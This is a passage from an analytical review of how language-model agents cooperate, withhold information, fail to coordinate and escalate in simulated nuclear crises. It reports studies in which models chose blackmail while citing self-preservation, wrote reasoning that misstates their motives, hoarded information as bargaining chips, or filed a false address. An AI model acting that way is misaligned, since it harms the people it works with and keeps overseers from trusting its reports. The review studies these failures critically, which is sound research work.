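If the diagnosis is right, models that lack skill should improve when someone explains the procedure, and unwilling models should improve when they are paid to share. Yadav and colleagues tested both remedies. In the protocol test, they told agents to follow the group's best policy of asking, sharing and submitting. In the bonus test, they paid an agent 1,000 dollars for every piece it shared. In a third test, they hid the other agents' revenues, in case seeing them made the models compete. The table shows how many tasks each group finished, out of a possible 204.

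| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

o3 fits the prediction for an unwilling model, since the bonus nearly tripled its output and helped it far more than the protocol did. Even so, it reached only half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini does not fit. The decomposition had classed it as unwilling, but the protocol helped it more than the bonus, and Yadav and colleagues then cite it as an example of a model that lacked skill. For o3-mini, the three remedies helped about equally.

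The protocol does not cleanly separate the two causes, because one of its three steps is an order to share. GPT-5-mini may have been willing to serve the group's goal but not have worked out that the best way to do so was to give information away unconditionally. That failure would be a weakness in strategic competence, even though it looks like unwillingness to share. Testing each remedy under each automated condition would help. If a bonus for sharing raised a model's output when software made the requests, and the instruction to share did not, a lack of willingness would be the more likely problem.

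When Yadav and colleagues hid the rankings, they also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled from a very low level, perhaps because it was less competitive without the rankings or because it coped better with a shorter prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell, but by no more than it varies between runs.

### Instructing a model to play a part

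Another way to hold skill fixed is to tell a model what disposition to have. If a model defects by default but cooperates sensibly when asked to be altruistic, it has the skills that cooperation needs in that game. If it cooperates by default and still cooperates when asked to be selfish, it may not know how to exploit other players.

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, made an early attempt at this with three versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three role descriptions, such as "a selfless philanthropist" or "a shrewd businessperson", for each of four dispositions, and three neutral ones for comparison. Each description appeared in 30 prompts that varied the option labels, their order and other details. The models played a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, and a dictator game in which they divided the money. The table shows,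 for each group, the percentage of rounds in which the models cooperated and the percentage of the money they gave away.

| Assigned role | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 44 |
| Cooperative | 62 | 38 |
| Neutral | 56 | 18 |
| Selfish | 41 | 5 |
| Competitive | 34 | 3 |

In the dictator game, the models clearly played selfish and generous roles differently, though they barely distinguished an altruist from a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma results are harder to interpret. One partner program always cooperated, one always defected, and two copied the model's previous move, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection. Against the copying program that starts with cooperation, a selfish player earns 32 dollars by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last, but only 22 by always defecting. A selfish player who knew each partner's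 strategy would cooperate in five rounds out of six with each copying program and never with the other two, or about 42 percent of the time. The selfish roles cooperated 41 percent of the time on average, which could therefore reflect either excellent play or a half-hearted attempt at acting selfish.

Results for each partner are more useful than the average. With the selfish roles, the two older versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated more with partners who cooperated, while the newest showed no clear response to its partner. Phelps and Russell considered the newest version closest to their hypothesis, because they had predicted that selfish players would cooperate as little as possible with everyone. But in a repeated game, an egoist who ignores how partners respond is playing badly. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal (2026)* cites 2025 experiments with four newer models,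 in which cooperative and selfish personalities also changed how the models defected, though not always as game theory predicts.

A role such as a ruthless trader also brings in habits and goals other than selfishness. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models (2026)* asks a model to divide 100 dollars after prompts that differ in one word, "generous" or "selfish". This comparison is cleaner, but the word almost states the answer. A model could keep the money because it associates "selfish" with keeping, without considering what anyone would earn.

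*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which such an association can go wrong. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take three quarters of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. A taker earns 30 at the first step and 180 at the sixth. Passing at the sixth step leaves both players with nothing in one version and splits the pot equally in the other. Saponara and colleagues showed each of eight models a real person's choices in a test of social value orientation, which measures how much weight someone puts on another person's money. They then asked the model to act on those preferences.

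The more generous the profile, the less likely the models were to take the pot, except at the sixth step of the version that ends with nothing, where passing hurts both players. At that step, the models took the pot more than 80 percent of the time, and slightly more often with generous profiles. This is good evidence that the models, as a group, were using the payoffs and not just linking generosity with passing.

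A model can act a part convincingly without understanding the game, though, so likeness to human behaviour is a poor substitute for a comprehension check. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23 percent overall on the comprehension test, while most of the models scored above 97 percent. The two GPT models got the fourth question wrong almost every time. Yet GPT-5.4-mini played most like people in the version with the equal split. In the other version, all but two models were further from human play than a player who tosses a coin at each step.

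The same models had no stable preferences of their own. When Saponara and colleagues gave them the orientation test without a profile, the results changed with the order of the options. GPT-5.4 looked selfish when it chose for itself and generous when it predicted what a participant would choose. On average, the models' scores also did not explain how they played the centipede game. Saponara and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the answers less steady. Still, being able to act out a disposition seems to be separate from having one. Assigning a model a role can therefore show what it is able to do in a game, but measuring its usual behaviour requires prompts that do not assign a role.

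*EconEvals (2025)* argues that a score for an economic tendency means little without scores for competency at the task and for reliability, which is whether the tendency persists when the test is repeated. By that standard, the orientation scores fail on reliability, and three of the eight models fail on competency.

A researcher can also change the disposition inside the model. *Persona Vectors in Games (2026)* describes steering a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, along an internal direction associated with altruism, which changed how many dollars it shared. However, the model's statements and actions could diverge, so a model that sounds more generous may not play more generously.

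### What written reasoning can show about motive

Yadav and colleagues asked every agent to record its "private thoughts" each round and searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one thought, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". o3 also used trading and negotiation terms 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, although the task had no market.

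o3-mini is again the awkward case. Only 0.1 percent of its thoughts contained such phrases. The runs from which Yadav and colleagues took these thoughts averaged just 27 finished tasks, far below its baseline of 103, so o3-mini hardly mentioned withholding even when its groups did very badly. Its reasoning gives almost no support to the view that it was unwilling.

The search only matched patterns of words, so it could count an agent's refusal to withhold anything as withholding, and "leverage" may refer to making use of data. More importantly, the prompt required private thoughts in every reply and told agents to explain their complete strategy, so these thoughts were not the models' raw reasoning. The sample reply lists actions before thoughts, and a model that keeps to this order explains its moves after it has written them. The sample thought also mentions helping another agent, which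 may have encouraged cooperative language. However, the software included earlier thoughts in later prompts, so a remark about bargaining in round 3 could still affect what the model did in round 4.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, a long passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence (2025)* compares this to a person thinking aloud, which often gives some insight into how she solves a problem, but warns that chains of thought often misstate why a model gave its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. Since that process is hard to observe, they look for inconsistencies. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)* describes models that change their answer because of a hint in the prompt and then argue for the new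 answer. It found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

*Lie to Me (2026)* reviews several tests of faithfulness, in which researchers cut chains of thought short, insert mistakes or reword them to see whether the answer changes. They have concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The review also cites some work suggesting that a model's internal reasoning is more faithful than the text it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* studies this kind of gap in open reasoning models. Yadav and colleagues analysed thoughts in the visible reply, which are probably less reliable than internal reasoning.

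A stated motive can be almost irrelevant to a decision. *Thought Branches (2025)* studied four reasoning models in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. The models sometimes wrote about wanting to preserve themselves, and the researchers removed those sentences and had the models rewrite the rest of their reasoning many times. Remarks about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and removing them hardly changed whether the model chose blackmail. The remarks seem to have been justifications more than causes, though someone reading a single transcript would probably have named self-preservation as the motive.

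Researchers could treat o3's talk of bargaining in the same way, by removing it and seeing whether the withholding stops. They could also test whether o3 holds information back in order to trade it, since it should then share more when trading is pointless. To make trading pointless, software could immediately answer all of o3's own requests while leaving o3 to decide whether to answer everyone else's. In Auto-Fulfill, software answered the other agents' requests as well. If o3 still withheld, bargaining would not be the reason, however often it wrote about leverage. For now, the best evidence that o3's talk of bargaining reflected its motives is that a small payment for sharing changed its behaviour more than any other model's.

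## When agents fail each other, is it miscoordination or conflict?

One agent's willingness to help explains only part of a joint failure, because the result also depends on how all the agents' choices combine. Hammond and colleagues sort joint failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. In conflict, agents whose goals differ but partly overlap reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists say such a result lies off the Pareto frontier. In collusion, agents cooperate in an unwanted way that harms others, as when competing firms raise their prices together at their customers' expense.

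Agents have the same goal only if they rank all possible results in the same order. Two runners who both want the gold medal are rivals, because each wants to be the one who wins it. Drivers who all want to let an ambulance through share a goal, but they can still fail to clear the road. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, so one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. A pair trained on the same country's rules would be a better comparison, because the extra training may have caused some of the failures.

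### Cases on the border

This broad definition of conflict depends only on the agents' goals and the result, not on what went wrong in between. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate contracts for buyers and sellers with different interests. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements, another contract would have served at least one side better without hurting the other. Under the broad definition, all 73 are conflicts, even though both sides signed and the agents may simply have overlooked a better contract. For diagnosis, it is more useful to call a loss a conflict only when incompatible goals caused it.

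Some cases are still hard to classify as miscoordination or conflict. Suppose two firms invest 30 and 70 in a project that will earn a profit of 100. The smaller investor's agent believes in equal shares and asks for 50. The larger investor's agent believes profits should be split in proportion to investment and asks for 70. Their demands add up to 120, and the project falls through. Both firms would have preferred either split to nothing, and if either were sure that the other would never give way, it would do best to accept the other's split. Their problem is therefore like that of drivers who must all choose the same side of the road, except that each firm prefers a different outcome.

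Stastny and colleagues argued in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that learning methods which produce cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas fail in bargaining problems where agents follow different norms. Training agents that can follow more than one norm increased cooperation considerably, but some failures remained because an agent that will accept any norm is easy to exploit.

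A researcher can find out whether an agent sincerely holds a fairness norm by swapping the roles. If the agent argues for equal shares when it has invested less and for proportional shares when it has invested more, its idea of fairness depends on its interest. If it defends the same principle in both roles, the two sides disagree about what is fair, and they might settle this by choosing a rule before either learns how much it will invest.

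### Why capable parties still fight

Wars, strikes and lawsuits use up resources, so both sides could usually have done better by agreeing in advance to the likely result. Suppose two states claim land worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning it, and each side loses 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders would ever fail to reach such a bargain, and gave three possible answers.

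One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. B does not know whether A is strong and would win with a probability of 80 percent, or weak and would win with 40 percent, and thinks both equally likely. A strong A expects 70 from war and a weak A expects 30. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects only 10. The lower offer gives B 40 on average, so B makes it and accepts a 50 percent chance of war. If A is strong, they fight, although an 80–20 split would have left each side 10 better off. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would gain 40 by making the same claim and being believed.

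Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to a deal. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but next year A would win a fight with a probability of 90 percent. B expects 40 from fighting now and nothing from fighting next year, when A could demand all the land. A would promise B half of it for good, since each would then get 50 instead of 40. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks today.

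The third explanation is that the prize, such as a throne, cannot be divided. With the original odds, B gets nothing by giving way and expects 30 from fighting. Fearon found this explanation less convincing than the other two because side payments often solve the problem. If A takes the throne and pays B 40, both do better than in a war.

In each case, both sides understand the game, play it well and don't want to hurt each other for its own sake. A fight between capable agents is therefore weak evidence that either is hostile. Hammond and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems may be able to make more credible commitments and be more transparent to one another than people can, which would weaken the first two causes. They note that many results in this area are still theoretical.

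### When defence looks like attack

Fear can produce hostility between parties that only want to be safe. A state that buys tanks to defend itself also becomes better at attacking, so its neighbour buys tanks too, and the first state feels its worry was justified. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in his analysis of this spiral in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders with peaceful intentions often assume others know this, and so see no innocent reason for the others to arm.

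To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its neighbour is hostile. A hostile neighbour has a 90 percent chance of buying tanks, and a merely frightened one has a 50 percent chance. If the neighbour buys tanks, the state should raise its estimate to 31 percent. If it wrongly thinks a non-hostile neighbour has only a 10 percent chance of buying tanks, it will raise its estimate to 69 percent. Even without this mistake, its estimate will reach 59 percent after three rounds of purchases if it treats each round as independent evidence.

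Restraint can end a spiral, but it can also invite an attack if the neighbour is hostile. To tell these cases apart, the state needs to watch for choices that a frightened neighbour is more likely to make than an aggressor, such as building fixed fortifications or letting inspectors in. If hostile states made such a choice 10 percent of the time and frightened ones 50 percent, seeing it once would lower the estimated chance that the neighbour is hostile from 20 to 5 percent.

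### How one error becomes a feud

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can start a feud by accident. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. They earn 3 each per round until one defects by mistake. The table shows what happens next, with the player who made the error listed first.

| Round | Both copy | Points | The player who erred is contrite | Points |
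|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (error) | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |

After one error, two players who copy each other's last move take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round. A second error can restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection. If errors keep occurring with a small, fixed probability, in the long run the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25 points. Each then cooperates only half the time, although neither meant to defect first.

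Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared ways to recover from an accidental defection. A contrite player accepts punishment for her own mistake without hitting back, as in the table, so the two players lose only 2 points between them. A generous player lets some of the other's defections go unpunished. If both players forgive a third of defections, they lose an average of 3 points between them after an error, and if they forgive a tenth, they lose 10. But a partner can exploit too much generosity. He gains 2 points by defecting once and then loses 3 if she punishes him, so he benefits on average from an occasional defection if she forgives more than a third of them.

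Wu and Axelrod found that generosity did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrition did even better against players who had. But contrition depends on a player knowing that she defected by mistake. If her partner misreads a cooperative move as a defection, she does not know that she has anything to make up for.

People cope well with accidental defections when they can see what others meant to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance sometimes reversed a player's move. When players could see both the intended and the actual move, they cooperated about as much as in games without noise. Most responded only to the intention, but some also considered the result. When cooperation paid well, some forgave an attempted defection that had failed, and when it paid poorly, some punished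 an accidental defection.

### Replaying the failure

After agents fail, a researcher can rerun the situation with one change. The table lists four such changes and the most natural reading of each result.

| Change | If the result improves | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agents talk freely before they act | They lacked information or trust | Their interests clash, or they do not know what to discuss |
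| Pay every agent the group's average payoff | Their separate interests got in the way | They lack a skill, follow different conventions or distrust each other |
| Show what each agent meant to do | They had mistaken accidents for hostility | They object to what the others intended |
| Let the agents revise their moves in turn after seeing the others' | They had predicted one another wrongly | Someone is unwilling, or nobody can improve matters alone |

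No single replay can show whether a failure was miscoordination or conflict. According to Hammond and colleagues, agents with the same preferences can coordinate simply by having one of them announce what it will do, because none of them has a reason to lie. But agents also have to notice that they need to coordinate, and two drivers who each assume that everyone pulls over to the right will not bring it up. Talking can also resolve a real conflict, for instance by letting the two investors agree on 60 and 40, so better results with communication do not prove that the agents' goals were compatible.

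Equal pay removes the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player then does best by raising the total. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1.2, it also splits the loss when one hunter goes for the stag alone, so each hunter needs to be only 27 percent sure of her partner instead of 55 percent. Hunters who catch the stag under equal pay may therefore still not trust each other much. Letting the hunters revise their choices can mislead too. If both have chosen hares, neither gains by switching alone, so neither will, even if both would love to hunt the stag.

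Language models also vary from run to run, so researchers should replay the unchanged situation too. If a team succeeds in 60 percent of reruns without talking, a single success after the agents have talked is weak evidence that talking helped.

Some comparisons in *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) work like such replays. In one task, two agents had to find out which of two authors had won more awards. The first agent's documents listed three awards for the first author and none for the second, and it answered before its partner, whose documents listed four awards for the second author, got a turn. When the rules required the conversation to open with a question, the first agent asked for the missing facts, received them and answered correctly. In another task, five agents had to agree on a meeting time. Four voted for a time that suited everyone, but the fifth only repeated it, and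 the leader kept waiting for its vote until the rounds ran out. With a fixed voting format, the team agreed on that time in the third round. Both failures look like miscoordination, although Chu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not claim they are typical.

### What the failure labels record

Researchers also read the logs of failed runs and sort the problems into categories. Many use MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It groups fourteen failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The modes include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and stopping too early.

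In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) classified the problems that arose when two agents could solve a puzzle only together, for example because one could see a map and the other could move. Both agents were copies of GPT-4o, by now an old model, and they shared a goal, so a clash of interests could not explain their failures. GPT-4o also served as the judge and found 1,621 problems in 400 conversations. Software grouped similar problems into three categories and split each in two, so the total of six patterns is a result of the method. Coordination problems made up 52 percent of the total, trouble adapting to feedback or tracking progress 36 percent, and misreading the picture or the space 12 percent.

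An error labeled in a failed run may not have caused the failure. The most common pattern in *PARLEY*, a failure to verify progress, appeared in 89 percent of the successful conversations and 70 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Ignoring feedback is a more likely cause, since it appeared in 22 percent of successes and 79 percent of failures. Instructions that addressed all six patterns raised the success rate from 60.5 to 70.5 percent, but this gain does not show which one mattered. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found at least one error in 91 percent of the successful debates they examined. The failed debates differed mostly in that the group did not recover. A wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones.

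A label such as "withheld information" is even harder to interpret because it suggests a motive. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports this MAST label for 18.5 percent of conversations in one condition and 18.7 percent in another, and warns that it is a judgment about a whole conversation. Counting the private facts the agents shared measures something else. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the same label at 0.85 percent in the original MAST data. The models, tasks and judges differed, so the gap does not show that one set of agents was more secretive.

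Shekkizhar and colleagues collected cases in which the same symptom had different causes. One agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never asked the agent in its directory that had it. A second agent claimed to have no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. In a security task, a third agent had private instructions to cover up which computer an attacker had used, and it filed a false address even after a partner sent it proof of the real one. Only the third agent concealed anything on purpose, and it was following its instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outside observer cannot tell a mistaken "not provided" from a deliberate lie without records of what each agent had and did. They gathered these cases from more than 2,500 runs, mostly with automatic tagging and some human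 checks, and make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

Annotators agree fairly well on the labels. Studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts who developed MAST reached 0.88 among themselves. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.77 between those experts and a language model, and reports 87.5 percent exact agreement on the main label in its own data. Pitre and colleagues had three people label 200 failed debates, and measured overlap as the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number either used. It was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones.

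These figures are averages, and they can hide disagreement about rare labels. If two annotators each apply a label to 1 percent of logs at random, they will agree on about 98 percent of the logs. Judgments about causes also seem less reliable than judgments about events. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges could disagree about why a run had failed even with the same inputs and definitions. Even annotators who all agree that an agent "withheld" something may be making the same wrong guess about its reasons.

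Recording an event separately from its explanation is safer. The event might be that a fact never reached the agent that needed it. Logs can often show whether the other agent had the fact, whether anyone asked for it and whether the request arrived. If the agent had the fact and received the request, the next question is what downside sharing would have had for it or the person it works for. Sharing had no downside in Yadav and colleagues' task, so a refusal there needs some other explanation, such as an attempt to bargain. An agent that keeps its client's lowest acceptable price from a buyer also withholds information, but doing so is part of its job.

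## What does escalation by language models in crisis simulations show?

When an agent in a simulated crisis threatens a nuclear strike, the log records the threat but not the reason for it. Escalation, a move to a more forceful or damaging level of hostile action, can also come from fear, a mistake or the rules of the simulation, so the threat alone doesn't show that the model is aggressive.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews three early studies, all from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their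 choices shifted when the scenario changed. Describing the players as pacifists made no significant difference. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but an escalatory move still has at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
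|---|---|
| The model prefers force | It escalates even when restraint would serve its goal better |
| It misreads its opponent | It escalates when it wrongly expects an attack, and holds back otherwise |
| It follows the goal in the prompt | It stops escalating when the goal rewards restraint |
| It imitates stories about war | Its moves depend on the role or country it plays more than on the stakes |
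| It misjudges the options | It ranks them differently from the researcher |
| Chance | The same situation produces other moves when rerun |

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option, or rung, had a score between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only the names and descriptions. The table shows seven of the rungs.

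| Score | Option | Description |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
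| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Major cities targeted, with a demand for surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

A model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The opponent saw the signal only after both had moved. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had limits of 12 to 20 turns.

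| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses, deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Average score of moves, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average score of moves, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Average size of forecast error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average underestimate of the opponent's move | −6 | +43 | −55 |

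GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when there was a deadline. Without a deadline, its highest move in a game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900, between a threat against cities and a final warning before a strategic strike. None of the three models chose any of the eight concessions, which range from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. The mildest move they made was Return to Start Line, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time.

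Chance can't explain the lack of concessions, since a player choosing at random would have conceded about 175 times in the roughly 650 choices the models made. Chance is also unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5.2, which reached 450 or more in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself). If the deadline made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand.

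The share of games in which a model reached 450 is a weaker measure of its habits, because a single such move is enough for a game to count, which makes a rare choice look common. Six of the 30 options score 450 or more, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them at least once in 91 percent of games lasting eleven turns, the average length with a deadline. Based on Payne's figures, moves of 450 or more made up at most about 11 percent of all moves.

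### What the rules rewarded

After each turn, the state that chose the higher-scoring option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of 5 points won the game outright, and at a deadline the state with more territory won. If one state launched an assault and the other made a concession, the conceding state lost more ground than if it had stood still. The models did not see the scores, but they saw the territorial balance and often wrote about it, so they could have noticed that the more forceful side gained.

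Under these rules, a concession is a bad move for a player who wants to win. It also isn't cooperation in the social-dilemma sense, because the opponent gains exactly as much territory as the player gives up. Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma but also says of territory that "one side's gain is the other's loss", which rules out any joint gain in territory. Both sides had an interest in keeping their armies intact, but the victory rule didn't take that into account.

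The mass death threatened in these simulations is fictional, so a model had a strong reason for restraint only if it took the story seriously rather than treating it as a game. A model's refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence that it is unwilling to cooperate, though it does suggest that the model gave the imagined victims less weight than winning.

The scenario prompts also instructed the models to be forceful. In the resource scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. The prompt for the first-strike scenario stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Gemini, playing that scenario, made the tournament's only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, on turn 4. Claude was more sceptical, noting significant gaps in its intelligence reports. It opened by returning its forces to the start line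 and eventually won. The instructions left some room for restraint, but Gemini's choice can hardly count as aggression against the prompt writer's wishes.

Deadlines give players another reason to escalate, because nobody can answer a strike on the last turn. In one resource game, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15 and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. This is competent play for a player whose only goal is territory, and the same logic leads selfish players to defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

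It is still unclear how much of the change in GPT-5.2 came from the deadline itself. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifts in global power, while those with one were about a winner-takes-all contest, an imminent first strike, the overthrow of the government and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the content of the scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds where GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. That is the right kind of comparison, but he does not list that scenario among those without a deadline, so those rounds are not part of the comparison that shows the jump from 175 to 900.

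Writers in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, ran their own crisis simulations without giving the models goals, and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They suggest that escalation depends on a game's objectives and not on the model's disposition. But they ran only three cases a few times each, and they admit that they cannot tell which of the two changes mattered.

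Models that played under the same rules behaved very differently, so the rules cannot explain the difference. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities in the same scenario. In several games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent was likely to exploit its restraint, but it stayed restrained anyway. This restraint looks like a preference, since GPT-5.2 understood the problem and still chose the losing move, and it is the tournament's best evidence of a disposition.

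Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned this restraint through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. He cannot check this from outside the company. Some of the restraint seems to have survived the deadlines. When GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes in one game, it specified that they should avoid population centres. But a different story, a deadline or both overrode most of the restraint.

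### Misreadings and accidents

Every model forecast its opponent's move before choosing its own, so Payne can study misperception. Gemini expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were, by 55 points on average, so some of its escalation may have been defensive, as in a security spiral. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, yet it reached 450 more often than the others. On turn 40 of one game, it signalled a move of 175 and made one of 850, explaining that it was going far beyond what it expected from its opponent because its position was catastrophic. That move is consistent with fear of losing but not with fear of an attack.

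GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, which would make a player complacent rather than frightened. The other models also suffered badly near deadlines when they underestimated an opponent. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was failing and predicted that it would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

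These forecasts are less precise than they look, because Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points of the real move. At the lower end of the ladder, a model could predict artillery exchanges and limited air strikes (60 points) when its opponent chose all-out conventional war (100 points), and the forecast would still count as exact. He uses a similar margin to judge whether models kept to their signals, which they did about 70 percent of the time.

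Averages over a whole tournament also cannot show whether a wrong forecast caused a particular escalation. That would require sorting the turns by forecast. A model that escalates when it expects an attack and holds back when it expects restraint is probably defending itself, while one that escalates most when it expects restraint is exploiting its opponent. Payne has published his data, so someone could run this test. Even then, the forecast may have influenced the move, because it was already in the prompt when the model chose.

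The simulation itself caused some of the escalation. Whenever a model chose a move of 125 or more, the software had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher, depending on how great the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be. Only the player whose move was replaced learned that it was an accident. At a 10 percent risk, a player who makes ten such moves has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

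Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars came about this way. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), one rung below the top. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), and the software raised that by the largest jump it allowed. Payne explains this in his main text, although several of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objected that his totals present these moves as the models' own behaviour. The objection is fair. Testing how models cope with accidents is useful, but the totals should separate what a model chose from what resulted.

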